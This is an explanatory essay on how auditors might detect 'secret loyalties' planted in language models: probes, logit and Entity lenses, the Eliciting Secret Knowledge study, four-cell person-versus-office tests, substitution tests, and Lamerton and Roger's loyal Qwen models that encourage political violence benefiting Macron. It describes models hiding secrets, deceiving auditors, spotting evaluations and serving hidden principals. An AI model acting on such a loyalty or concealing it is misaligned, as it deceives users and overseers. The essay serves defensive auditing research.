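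Low similarity does not mean that the label fails to evoke the city. The vector *v* includes every difference between the two names, including their spelling. Suppose that *v* has a component of length 1 for identity and a perpendicular component of length 5 for spelling. A learned vector consisting of the identity component alone would have a similarity to *v* of

*1/√26 ≈ 0.20*

even though it carries the whole identity signal. If each training run also adds its own unrelated component of length 3, two runs would have a similarity of only 0.1. Another possibility is that the learned vector has little in common with the city's representation, and that later layers convert it into that representation. Models do something comparable when a question describes an entity without naming it, according to research that *Before the Word* (2026) summarizes.

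These vectors also come from a rather artificial setting. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers, the model almost completely failed the tests on hidden cities and functions, but it did better when they fine-tuned a single layer.

In a more direct test, the experimenter would train a model to associate "Larkspur" with the finance minister and another codeword with a different politician. The experimenter would then train a probe for the minister using only her usual name, and apply it to both codewords at every layer. A clearly higher score for "Larkspur" would show that the codeword activates the model's representation of her, and an auditor could use the scores to choose which layers to examine. A probe that responds only to the spelling of her name would not produce this difference.

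### Secrets that a model does not say aloud

The *logit lens* can sometimes reveal what a model has in mind without a probe for any candidate. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix *U*, which produces one score, or logit, for each item in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation *h_ℓ* at an earlier layer *ℓ*:

*scores = U·norm(h_ℓ)*

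where *norm* is the rescaling that the model normally performs just before this step. The items with the highest scores approximate what the model would say if it stopped at that layer.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested the logit lens and other tools on three kinds of model that use a piece of information but deny having it. The *Taboo* model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The *user-gender* model tailors its answers to the user's gender but claims not to know it. The *side-constraint* model follows an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and refuses to reveal what the instruction means. The Taboo model most resembles a model that has linked a codeword to a known party, because it acts on a familiar concept whose name does not appear in its training data.

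A small language model acted as auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the suspect model and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It had one guess at the word, a choice of two genders, and five guesses at the encoded instruction. For the instruction, the figures below are similarity scores for the best guess, not success rates.

| Prompt and tool | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
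|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary requests** | | | |
| No tool | 42.1% | 51.8% | 23.7% |
| Logit lens | 84.0% | 68.2% | 18.5% |
| Vocabulary items most similar to the activation | 85.1% | 55.7% | 48.8% |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 62.4% | 85.4% | 19.9% |
| **Demands to reveal the secret** | | | |
| No tool | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4% |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1.4% | 87.0% | 26.3% |
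| Starting the model's reply for it | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Having the model write the user's message | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8% |

When the Taboo model was giving hints, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success rate. Applying the logit lens to the original model, before fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 19.4%, so the useful signal came from the secret-keeping model and not from the prompt. When a prompt demanded the secret, the white-box tools were nearly useless against the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without representing the word internally. An auditor looking for Larkspur should therefore give the model tasks that the loyalty would affect, such as comparing two shipping policies, instead of only asking whom it serves.

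The two techniques that manipulate the conversation worked best when prompts demanded the secret, and they need no access to activations. They did badly with the Taboo model because its training had strongly suppressed one English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results noticeably. An auditor who suspects that training has suppressed the minister's name could ask for it in another script, or ask for her office instead.

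An earlier draft of the study reported much better white-box results for the Taboo model. In that draft, the model was trained only on material about the secret word, which biased its activations towards the word in general. The final version mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to prevent this. White-box results on narrowly trained loyal models could be too optimistic for the same reason.

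### Why names are harder to read than words

"Gold" is a good target for the logit lens because it is a common word and so is likely to be a single token in a model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of the Pythia models, a family of open research models, has about 50,000 tokens, far too few to include most people's names. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that 87% of the names in the test set of a standard collection took up two or more tokens. It gives the example of "Mandelbrot", which splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t".

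The logit lens ranks single tokens, so at best it shows one piece of a name that spans several tokens. If the deputy director is called Anna Schmidt and the lens shows "Anna", the auditor has learned very little. The lens also tends to show what the model is about to write rather than what it has just read, so at the word "Larkspur" the highest-scoring token might be a verb that could come next.

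The logit lens can fail to reveal even a common name. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Gemma on the label for Tokyo, then used the logit lens to read the vector that the layer had learned to add. The top tokens were unrelated fragments in several languages.

Morand and colleagues developed an extension, the *Entity Lens*, that can write out a whole name. For each layer, they train one additional vector that prompts the model to generate the name from a single activation, without the original sentence. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly but only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models seem to encode names differently from arbitrary text. The 65% figure is conservative because it excludes answers an auditor would accept, such as "New York City" when the text had "NYC".

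The Entity Lens's success depended more on how often a name occurs in ordinary text than on how many tokens it has. It should therefore work better for the finance minister than for the deputy director, even if both names have three tokens. Nobody has tried it on a codeword. An auditor who suspects that "Larkspur" is a codeword could apply the lens to the activation at that word and check whether it produces the minister's name. An auditor with no codeword in mind could apply it just before the model answers a question about shipping tax, or use a second model trained to describe activations in free text, whose output is not limited to names.

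## Loyalty to whoever holds a role

Unlike a principal hidden behind a codeword, a principal defined by a role can change after the attacker has planted the loyalty, and the attacker may not know who will eventually benefit. If a model is loyal to whoever is deputy director of the regional procurement office, it will serve Anna Schmidt until she retires and then her successor. An auditor could test Schmidt's name, and later her successor's, and miss the loyalty both times because it attaches to the post.

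### A person or an office

"Maria wants to please her boss" can mean two things. Maria may want to please Joan, who is currently her boss, and would still want to if Joan moved to another company. Philosophers call this reading *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". Or Maria may want to please whoever is her boss, and would lose interest in Joan if somebody else took over. This reading is *de dicto*, "about what is said", because the description "her boss" determines whom she wants to please. Person-based loyalty is de re, and role-based loyalty is de dicto.

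While Joan remains the boss, Maria behaves the same way whether she is loyal to Joan or to whoever is boss. Training examples can be ambiguous in the same way. If every example that favours Schmidt also calls her the deputy director, the examples fit loyalty to her and loyalty to her post equally well. The model could learn either loyalty or a mixture of the two, regardless of which the attacker intended.

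A leader who fears losing an election would presumably want a model that stays loyal to her afterwards, while a faction that expects to control an office through a series of people would want a model loyal to whoever holds that office.

A role-loyal model may not need to know who holds the role. It can promote what benefits the deputy director's post, such as a larger budget, without identifying anyone. The holder's private interests are harder to serve, because the model first has to work out who she is.

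*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an interpretability audit as a search for a specific entity with special status in guiding the model's actions. If a model is loyal to whoever holds a role, that entity may be the office itself, and an auditor working from a list of people will not test for it.

### The four-cell test

An auditor can separate the two loyalties by varying the person and the office independently. Suppose the auditor asks the model to choose between two bids, one of which would benefit a certain person. The prompt names either Schmidt or a stranger, and states that this person either does or does not hold the post. In each of the four cells, the auditor measures how much the benefit to that person shifts the model's choice, for instance as a difference in log-probability. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

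| What the model has | Schmidt in office (A) | Schmidt out of office (B) | Stranger in office (C) | Stranger out of office (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Schmidt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyalty to the office-holder | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Loyalty to Schmidt only while she is in office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No loyalty, but ordinary respect for the office | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An auditor who tests only Schmidt in office gets the same score from all three loyal models. With all four cells, the auditor can calculate

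*person effect = ((A − C) + (B − D))/2*

*office effect = ((A − B) + (C − D))/2*

*interaction = A − B − C + D*

Loyalty to Schmidt gives only a person effect, of 2, and loyalty to the office-holder gives only an office effect, of 2. Loyalty to Schmidt only while she is in office gives a person effect of 1, an office effect of 1 and an interaction of 2. The interaction is harder to measure because, if the four scores have independent errors of the same size, its standard error is twice that of the other two effects. The auditor therefore needs four times as many prompts to measure it with the same precision.

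A weak loyalty to whoever holds a role looks the same as ordinary respect for the office. A model with no hidden loyalty might reasonably give some weight to a deputy director's wishes in a procurement decision. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to run the same prompts on a model known to have no hidden loyalty, or check whether the audited model treats another post of similar rank and authority the same way.

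The test also depends on whether the model accepts the prompt's account of who holds the office. Suppose a model is loyal to whoever is finance minister and learned in pretraining that a certain politician holds the post. The auditor writes prompts in which she has left or a stranger has replaced her. If the model accepts this in only a quarter of runs and otherwise relies on its training, the average scores will be 2 for the politician in office, 1.5 for the politician out of office, 0.5 for the stranger in office and 0 for the stranger out of office. The person effect is then 1.5 and the office effect 0.5, so the auditor would conclude that the loyalty is mostly to the politician, although it is entirely to the office.

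In the one study of planted facts that compared them, models held beliefs from the prompt less firmly than beliefs from training. The auditor can check whether the model accepts the prompt's premise by asking it who holds the office, or can avoid the problem by setting the scene in a year when the politician really was out of office. This part of the audit is easier with an obscure official like the deputy director, because the model probably doesn't know who holds the post and so has little existing belief to override.

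No published study seems to have tested all four cells on a loyal model. Lamerton and Roger replaced one politician with another, which changes the person and the office together and so compares cell A with cell D. Trained loyalty also tends to spread to similar politicians, which complicates the comparison.

### Recalling who holds the office

The auditor states in the prompts who holds the office. In ordinary use, a model loyal to a role has to get this information from its weights or the prompt.

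An AI system with a search tool can also look up the answer. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, did something similar in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. His question didn't mention Musk, but Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew it was an xAI product and looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

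If xAI's explanation is right, Grok identified Musk by a description, roughly "whoever runs the company that made me". xAI treated the behaviour as a fault to correct, so it is not an established case of secret loyalty. Willison's test doesn't show whether Grok would have followed a new owner.

Without a search tool, the model has to chain facts together from memory. When it does this without writing out the intermediate steps, researchers call it latent multi-step recall. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

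The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million interpretable features and drew an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influence other features and the output. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They then tested the map on the real model by inhibiting the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas ones and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

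The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A role-loyal model could likewise have a shortcut from the words "finance minister" to a policy she favours, without activating its representation of her. The Dallas circuit shows only that models can take the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers have found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

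Success on real facts can also be misleading, because the model may have memorized the final answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might associate her with the United States and guess correctly without recalling the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text.

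In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out memorization by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the question that combined both facts, so that the models could learn to connect them. The researchers then asked the combined question about the other 243 chains.

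All the models did well when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they had learned the separate facts almost perfectly. The order in which a model stores facts probably doesn't fully explain this failure. A model can't look up the birthplace of Russ's wife if the layers that store it come before the layers that identify her. But random storage would give the right order about half the time, so accuracy would be around 50% rather than at chance. Llama also still failed when the researchers forced it to store the facts in the right order.

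The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that invented people had, say, favourite programming languages, and then asked who created a certain person's favourite language. They averaged the results over 17 sets of such facts:

| Question | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| The invented fact alone | Over 99% |
| The real fact alone | About 65% |
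| Both combined | About 20% |

If the two accuracies were independent, the model would get both facts right about 64% of the time, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Models could also combine two invented facts at above-chance rates if both had appeared in the same training document.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the intermediate name is the obstacle. In training, a model learns to *produce* "Hay" when asked about Russ, and separately learns what follows when it *reads* "Hay". The internal pattern that prepares the model to say a name may not work for looking up facts about the person. If so, an auditor could have a related problem, though nobody has tested this on a probe. A probe trained on sentences that contain Schmidt's name might not respond when the model recalls her from the title "deputy director", even though the model could answer "Schmidt"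 if asked.

Pretraining on separate facts doesn't necessarily teach a model to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. Eight of the nine versions of the pretraining text also contained combined facts about one group of people, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The second group appeared only in separate biographies. After fine-tuning on questions about part of the first group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the rest of that group. Accuracy for the second group was 1–2% with all nine versions, even though the model trained on the version with only single facts recalled 97% of the single facts about that group.

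Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to certain people rather than a general method of combining facts. This would seriously limit a role-based loyalty, which is meant to extend to new holders of the role. A model might have learned to connect the deputy director's post to Schmidt's interests but be unable to connect it to her successor's.

These models had at most 774 million parameters, however, and the text was entirely synthetic. Larger models can combine real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test with questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Models had to answer immediately:

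| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Newer models may do better, though Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Getting from the deputy director's post to the brother's firm takes three steps, since the model must identify the holder of the post, then the holder's brother, then the brother's firm. Even a model that correctly answers a third of such three-step questions about well-known facts would probably answer a smaller share about these people.

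A model that can reason in writing doesn't have this limitation, but an auditor may then be able to read "the deputy director is Schmidt" in its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn against assuming that models *must* write such steps down, because the failures in their experiments depended heavily on how the models had learned the facts.

Recall also goes out of date. Without further training, the model will continue to recall whoever held the office in its training text. After Schmidt retires, a model that is loyal to her post but relies on recall will keep favouring her, and its behaviour will look exactly like loyalty to Schmidt. To follow the office to a new holder, it needs current information from a search tool or the prompt.

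### Finding the holder in the prompt

If the model reads an email that says "The deputy director is Omar Haddad and the treasurer is Lena Fischer", it has to remember which name belongs to which title, which researchers call *binding*. It needs no prior knowledge of Haddad. Karmim and colleagues note that the failures they studied do not extend to facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, without any fine-tuning, one relevant chain of facts and ten irrelevant ones in random order in its prompt, and it could sometimes combine the right two facts without written reasoning.

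*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines binding in sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves pie. The researchers used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that copies activations between runs on two versions of a text. In Gemma 2 2B, information about all the members of a group gathers at the last member, which is "pie" in "Ann loves pie".

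Word order may therefore matter in an audit. In "The deputy director is Omar Haddad", the name comes last, so the activation at "Haddad" can include his title. In "Omar Haddad is the deputy director", the name comes first and attention cannot use later words, so an auditor who reads the activation at the name will miss its link to the title. Reading activations at the name, the title and later mentions of the name would be safer.

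The experiments use far simpler text than an AI agent would read in an office. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also uses synthetic data, in which each name is a single token. Most real names are several tokens long, and an agent might read Haddad's title in one document and his name in another, many pages later. In such cases, the information could gather at a different position.

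An auditor could also use interchange interventions to run the four-cell test inside the model. The auditor would write one prompt in which Haddad is deputy director and Fischer is treasurer, and a second in which they have swapped jobs. Both prompts would ask for the same decision affecting them both. The auditor would then copy the activations that bind names to titles from the second run into the first, which would make Fischer deputy director. The model's favouritism follows the role if it starts to favour Fischer, and the person if it continues to favour Haddad. The swap of Texas for California uses the same logic, but no published work seems to apply it to a loyal model.

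### What a search by name would miss

How well a probe for the current office-holder works depends on when she took office and how famous she is. If the model learned in pretraining that a politician is finance minister, her name should evoke the office, and a loyalty to the office could affect the activations at her name. An auditor who tested her name might then detect this loyalty but mistake it for loyalty to her personally.

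If a new minister took office after the training data ended, the model doesn't connect her name with the ministry. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, generic name features activate an "unknown name" feature unless the model recognizes the person. A template sentence that asks for a briefing for her by name, without her title, would therefore miss the loyalty, even though she is the person it would serve.

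The words for a prominent office are common, so the office may be well represented. If "finance minister" occurs once per million tokens, an SAE needs about a million live features for an even chance of having one for it, by the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million. The model's knowledge of the office also still applies when the minister changes, so the office is a more stable target for a probe than any one name.

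This advantage largely disappears for minor posts. "Deputy director" and "procurement" are common terms, but the post's full title may be as rare as Schmidt's name. If the model represents the post by combining broader features, each feature also responds to many other offices, so an auditor would have to look for the combination.

Adding offices to the list of candidates makes the audit only slightly less sensitive. With 25 names and a 1% overall chance of a false alarm, the threshold in the earlier toy calculation was 3.35 standard deviations. Adding 25 offices raises it to 3.54, and the chance of detecting a signal of 3 standard deviations falls from 36% to 29%. But the audit then has some chance of finding loyalties that it would otherwise miss completely. Some roles, such as "the company that made me" and "the largest donor to the governing party", are not offices and will still be hard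 to anticipate.

### Telling loyalty to a role from knowledge of it

With a common role, the opposite risk is that an auditor mistakes ordinary activity for loyalty. A feature for the presidency should be active whenever a text mentions the president, in both clean and loyal models. If it is active on 95% of such texts in both, its activity is not evidence of loyalty.

The comparison is more useful on prompts unrelated to the role. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one in Anthropic's auditing game, pleasing reward models. They trained a dictionary of 10 million features on pretraining text that included the invented documents about the reward models' preferences, but no conversations. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about those preferences, but it was also active in all 100 short conversations with the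 model, whatever the subject. When the researchers presented the same 100 questions and statements without the conversational format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem, which related to one of the preferences.

Five other features that seemed related to the preferences were active in 19–100% of the conversations and 0–3% of the unformatted texts. The hidden objective was detectable because features for a narrow topic were active where the topic was irrelevant. A loyalty to the finance minister might be detectable in the same way if features for her ministry were active while the model compared two suppliers of office chairs.

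Two differences make this harder for a role. Text about the invented preferences was rare, so a feature for them would seldom be active for innocent reasons, while a feature for government ministers could respond to any mention of a budget or an official letter. The comparison was also between two formats in the same model, not between a loyal model and a clean one. Some features of authority or public office might be active in every conversation with a clean assistant, and an auditor would have to rule this out before treating them as suspicious. A narrow, dormant loyalty might not produce any feature that is active in every conversation.

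A model can also represent a role with several features, each tied to one aspect of it. In the Dallas example, one of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government. A feature labelled "finance minister" might respond to budget speeches but miss the minister's private dealings, which would matter more if the model's loyalty served her personally.

An auditor can test more directly whether the feature affects decisions that it shouldn't. The model with the hidden objective often added an unrequested rhyme after a poem, having learned that reward models score such rhymes highly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the invented preferences, the probability that it would begin such a rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. After answering a question about law schools, the model in 98% of samples either encouraged the user to vote or reminded them to report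 crimes to the emergency services. Suppressing the features reduced this to 6%.

To test for loyalty to whoever holds an office, an auditor could suppress the model's features for that office while it chooses between two bids. The prompt should not make the office relevant to the choice, or suppressing the features would affect a clean model too. If the suspect model's preference disappears while a clean model's choice barely changes, the office features were influencing the suspect model's decision, which knowledge of the office alone would not explain.

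A negative result would be less informative. The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mostly through pathways that did not depend on the features for reward-model preferences. Lindsey and colleagues think training had taught it a habit of adding chocolate to recipes alongside the general objective. A habit of favouring bids that mention the deputy director's office could likewise persist after the auditor suppressed every feature they had linked to the office.

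## Testing a list of candidate principals by substitution

An auditor can also look for a loyalty without first finding a feature or a probe direction for the principal. In a substitution test, the auditor gives the model a decision that could benefit someone, changes the beneficiary from run to run, and checks whether the model favours any of them. The prompt can state that Anna Schmidt is the deputy director and that her brother owns one of the two firms bidding for a contract, so the model doesn't need to have learned this in pretraining.

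### Holding the scenario fixed

Substitution tests are older than language models. Labour economists sent employers résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts. Similar tests on language models have had mixed results. Several found that models' hiring advice favours some groups over others. But when Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage applications, none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between asking the model to rate applicants and asking it to rank them affected the results about as much as changing the names.

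Models with no hidden loyalty can also treat names differently. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped names in sentences that already contained all the evidence needed for the right answer, so any change in the answer had to come from the name. Across about 1.9 billion data points from sixteen models, it found that a country's name could systematically shift a model's predictions. Favouring one candidate over another is therefore not enough to show that a model has a hidden loyalty.

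Two controls help. One is a comparison person *c*, with the same post as Schmidt and the same stake in the decision. The other is a reference model without the loyalty. Let *y* be how strongly a model prefers the bid that benefits the person in the prompt, as a difference in log-probability. The auditor calculates

*D = [y_suspect(Schmidt) − y_suspect(c)] − [y_reference(Schmidt) − y_reference(c)]*

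Suppose the suspect model scores 1.2 for Schmidt and 0.3 for the comparison person, while the reference model scores 0.4 and 0.2. Then *D* is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which means that the extra effect of Schmidt's name in the suspect model roughly doubles the odds that it chooses her brother's firm. 2vane makes a similar subtraction in LoyalLens and adds a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to measure how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

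If the auditor has no reference model, a model from another developer might serve as one. Banerjee points out that one attacker is unlikely to have compromised every leading developer, so a loyalty should show up as a disagreement between their models. This control is poorly matched, however, because two developers' models will also disagree about people for reasons unrelated to a hidden loyalty.

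The auditor also has to decide how close in quality to make the bids. If one bid is clearly better, a clean model should choose it whoever benefits, so favouritism is easy to recognize. But a loyal model that weighs the risk of detection would probably not favour its principal then. Two nearly equal bids would make favouritism easier to hide, and they would also reveal more of the innocent preferences that clean models have.

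The prompt can supply Schmidt's name, post and interests, but the model must have learned something in training that connects the person in the prompt with the person it serves. If the attacker's text called her "Larkspur", changing "Anna Schmidt" to another name may make no difference. LoyalLens provides the closest evidence that the test can work for somebody unknown to the pretrained model. Its loyal models favoured fictional principals in decisions that involved them, although 2vane already knew which principals to test.

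### What Lamerton and Roger's auditors found

The most detailed study of a planted loyalty is by Lamerton and Roger, but its principal, Emmanuel Macron, is very well known. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already leans that way and the action would help Macron. The training data also included conversations in which the user was not extreme, or wanted to help a different politician, and the model refused.

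On 200 new conversations that met the condition, each of the three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The models behaved normally in 97.5–98.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and in 99–100% of those where the user wanted to help another politician. An independent model wrote these test conversations, which makes it less likely that the loyal models were just responding to the style of their training data.

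Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits of the models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2, that they can have secret loyalties. At level 3, the auditor also knows the activation condition but not the principal. At level 4, the auditor knows the principal but not the activation condition, and at level 5, the auditor knows both.

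In one set of audits, the auditor used five fixed techniques: asking the model about its loyalty, starting its reply for it, starting its private notes for it, having it continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, so the percentages here are shares of 150 answers. "Diluted" models are versions of the 7B model whose training data was mostly ordinary conversation, with 3–12.5% loyal examples.

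| Model | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 (principal known) | Level 5 (both known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7B | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32B | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B, trained without refusals | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Three diluted 7B models | 0% | 0–0.7% | 0.7–4.0% |

Zero successes out of 150 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so a much larger sample might have included an occasional success. The scoring was also strict. Because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties they don't have, the automated judge was told to count an answer only if it named the principal, the activation condition and the behaviour. Even so, a reading of the answers it flagged showed that a third were false alarms, which the table excludes.

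The zeros at level 3 matter most for an obscure principal. Auditors at that level knew exactly when the loyalty would show but had no name to put in their prompts, and none of them succeeded. An auditor of a model loyal to the deputy director would start at level 2 and might reach level 3 with a lucky guess. To reach level 4, the auditor would have to think of a regional procurement official.

Lamerton and Roger also used the automated auditor Petri, which plays a character and holds whole conversations with the model. Petri's scores at levels 1–4 hardly distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones. At level 5, the researchers read the conversations themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of those with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B model and 40% with the 32B model. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty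 to Macron. Small models are often willing to help with extreme requests, and these requests happened to favour him. An auditor without a reference model could have concluded that the untrained model was more loyal than the trained one.

### Changing the name

To check that the loyalty was specific to Macron, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audits of the 7B model with four other politicians in his place. The fixed techniques revealed a loyalty in 18% of 50 answers when the prompts named Macron and in 4–8% when they named one of the others. Petri's conversations about Macron also scored higher than those about the others on three of its four measures. At level 4, where the auditor knew the name but not the activation condition, Petri found no meaningful difference between Macron and the others.

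The level 5 result is in the right direction but not strong. With 50 answers each, the confidence interval for Macron (10–31%) overlaps those for the other four. In the larger audit of 150 answers, the same model at the same level scored only 13.3%.

The difference between names was far larger in the researchers' own test conversations. The 7B model showed the loyalty in 69.5% of conversations about Macron and in none of 100 about eight other politicians. An auditor with those conversations would have needed only a handful of runs to identify Macron from a list. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the fixed techniques mostly involve asking the model about its loyalty, while the test conversations give it a chance to act on it. For that reason, an auditor running a substitution test should swap names in realistic decisions rather than in questions about whom the model serves.

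Realism may have mattered in another way, because the instructions for Petri at level 3 list three conditions for the loyalty, and the last is evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's test. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* raises the same difficulty for behavioural tests in general, because models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. A prompt that spells out how Anna Schmidt would profit from a contract, and exists in 200 versions that differ only in the name, could easily look like a test. The auditor could instead bury the connection in a long tender file, as it would be in an actual office.

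A fourth version of the model, a 7B model, had no refusals in its training data. It showed the loyal behaviour in 77% of the conversations where it was supposed to, but also in 39% of those in which an extreme user wanted to act *against* Macron and in 19% of those about other politicians. The judge made more mistakes on the last group, so the true figure there may be nearer 13%. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and 0 of 11 for another. Rates tended to be highest for the politicians most like Macron, though the number of conversations for each politician is small.

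This kind of spread would help an auditor whose list is incomplete. A sloppily trained loyalty to the deputy director might extend to procurement officials in other regions, and testing any of them could reveal a problem. But the three models trained with refusals showed the behaviour for other politicians at most once in 100 conversations. An attacker who makes a loyalty selective, perhaps only to keep ordinary users from noticing it, also removes the spread to similar people that an auditor could have detected.

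### Checking the training data instead

In the audit that worked best, Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 conversations from the diluted training sets and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5. They used no list of names and didn't tell Haiku about Macron or loyalties.

| Share of loyal examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyal examples |
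|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person would have had to read at most seven conversations to find one in which the model gives practical help with political violence. But in the most diluted set, the sample contained only one such conversation. If the true rate is one per 100, another sample of the same size would contain none about 37% of the time, so a developer would do better to scan the whole set.

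Planting a loyalty may also require an attacker to leave more evidence in the data than planting a simple backdoor. In the same study, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase reached 100% activation within 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. This somewhat supports Kwon's expectation that loyalties take more data.

Since the monitor had no list, its ratings would depend heavily on what the model does in the data, and not on whether the principal was Macron or the deputy director. Help with assassination is alarming whoever benefits, but a few thousand conversations in which an assistant recommends one competent building firm over another might all receive a rating of 1. Lamerton and Roger also caution that attackers can use data with no visible trace of the behaviour it instils.

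### Can anyone list the plausible principals?

Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the case for a list. A backdoor's trigger could be almost any string, so an auditor can't try them all. There are fewer actors to whom someone might plausibly train a model to be loyal: states, large corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organizations and AI companies. An auditor can therefore sensibly ask whether a model is loyal to a particular government. But Kwon notes that checking a suspected trigger takes one run, while checking for loyalty to one actor takes a whole set of tests in different contexts, and a password the auditor doesn't have can defeat them all. Banerjee is more optimistic and considers even the long version of his list, with up to 2,000 insiders, short enough to test one by one.

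Banerjee and Aarne's threat assessment lends some support to a short list. They regard states as the most likely attackers. They leave criminals out of the top group because tampering with a model is difficult and pays less than ransomware or stealing the model. If they are right, most people who would profit from a loyal model will never try to make one, probably including the deputy director.

But their report also supports an objection. The insiders it describes include junior engineers, who have hands-on access to training data and attract less attention than executives. Some insiders act on a personal grievance, and others work for a foreign intelligence service that has recruited them. A staff directory would give the auditor the name of every engineer, but not the name of the person who paid one of them.

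Outsiders are even harder to list. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to the developer, placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025 and thereby planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. If the same method can install a loyalty, the list of possible attackers is open-ended. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that it can, at least for sophisticated loyalties, because someone who poisons public data can't control what survives the developer's filters. The length of the list seems to depend mainly on whether the loyalty requires inside access. If it does, the suspects are a few thousand insiders and whoever directs them. But anyone with a website might be able to instill a crude habit of praising one firm.

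The principal could also be an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the potential attackers, because an AI system that helps train its successor could pass on its own goals. None of the lists of officials and executives would include such a system.

Another problem is that these lists name people who might attack, while a substitution test needs names the model will respond to, and these can differ even when the attacker is famous. Suppose a finance minister on every auditor's list arranges for a model to favour Halden Freight, a shell company she secretly owns. The auditor tests her name and finds nothing, because nothing in the model connects her with the company. An attacker can set up a company in an afternoon, and the auditor can't work out its name from a list of ministers.

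The list can also miss a principal who hasn't been chosen yet. A party official might want a model that serves whoever leads the party after the next election. The auditor can't list that person yet but could list the office, and the four-cell role test can separate the office from its holder.

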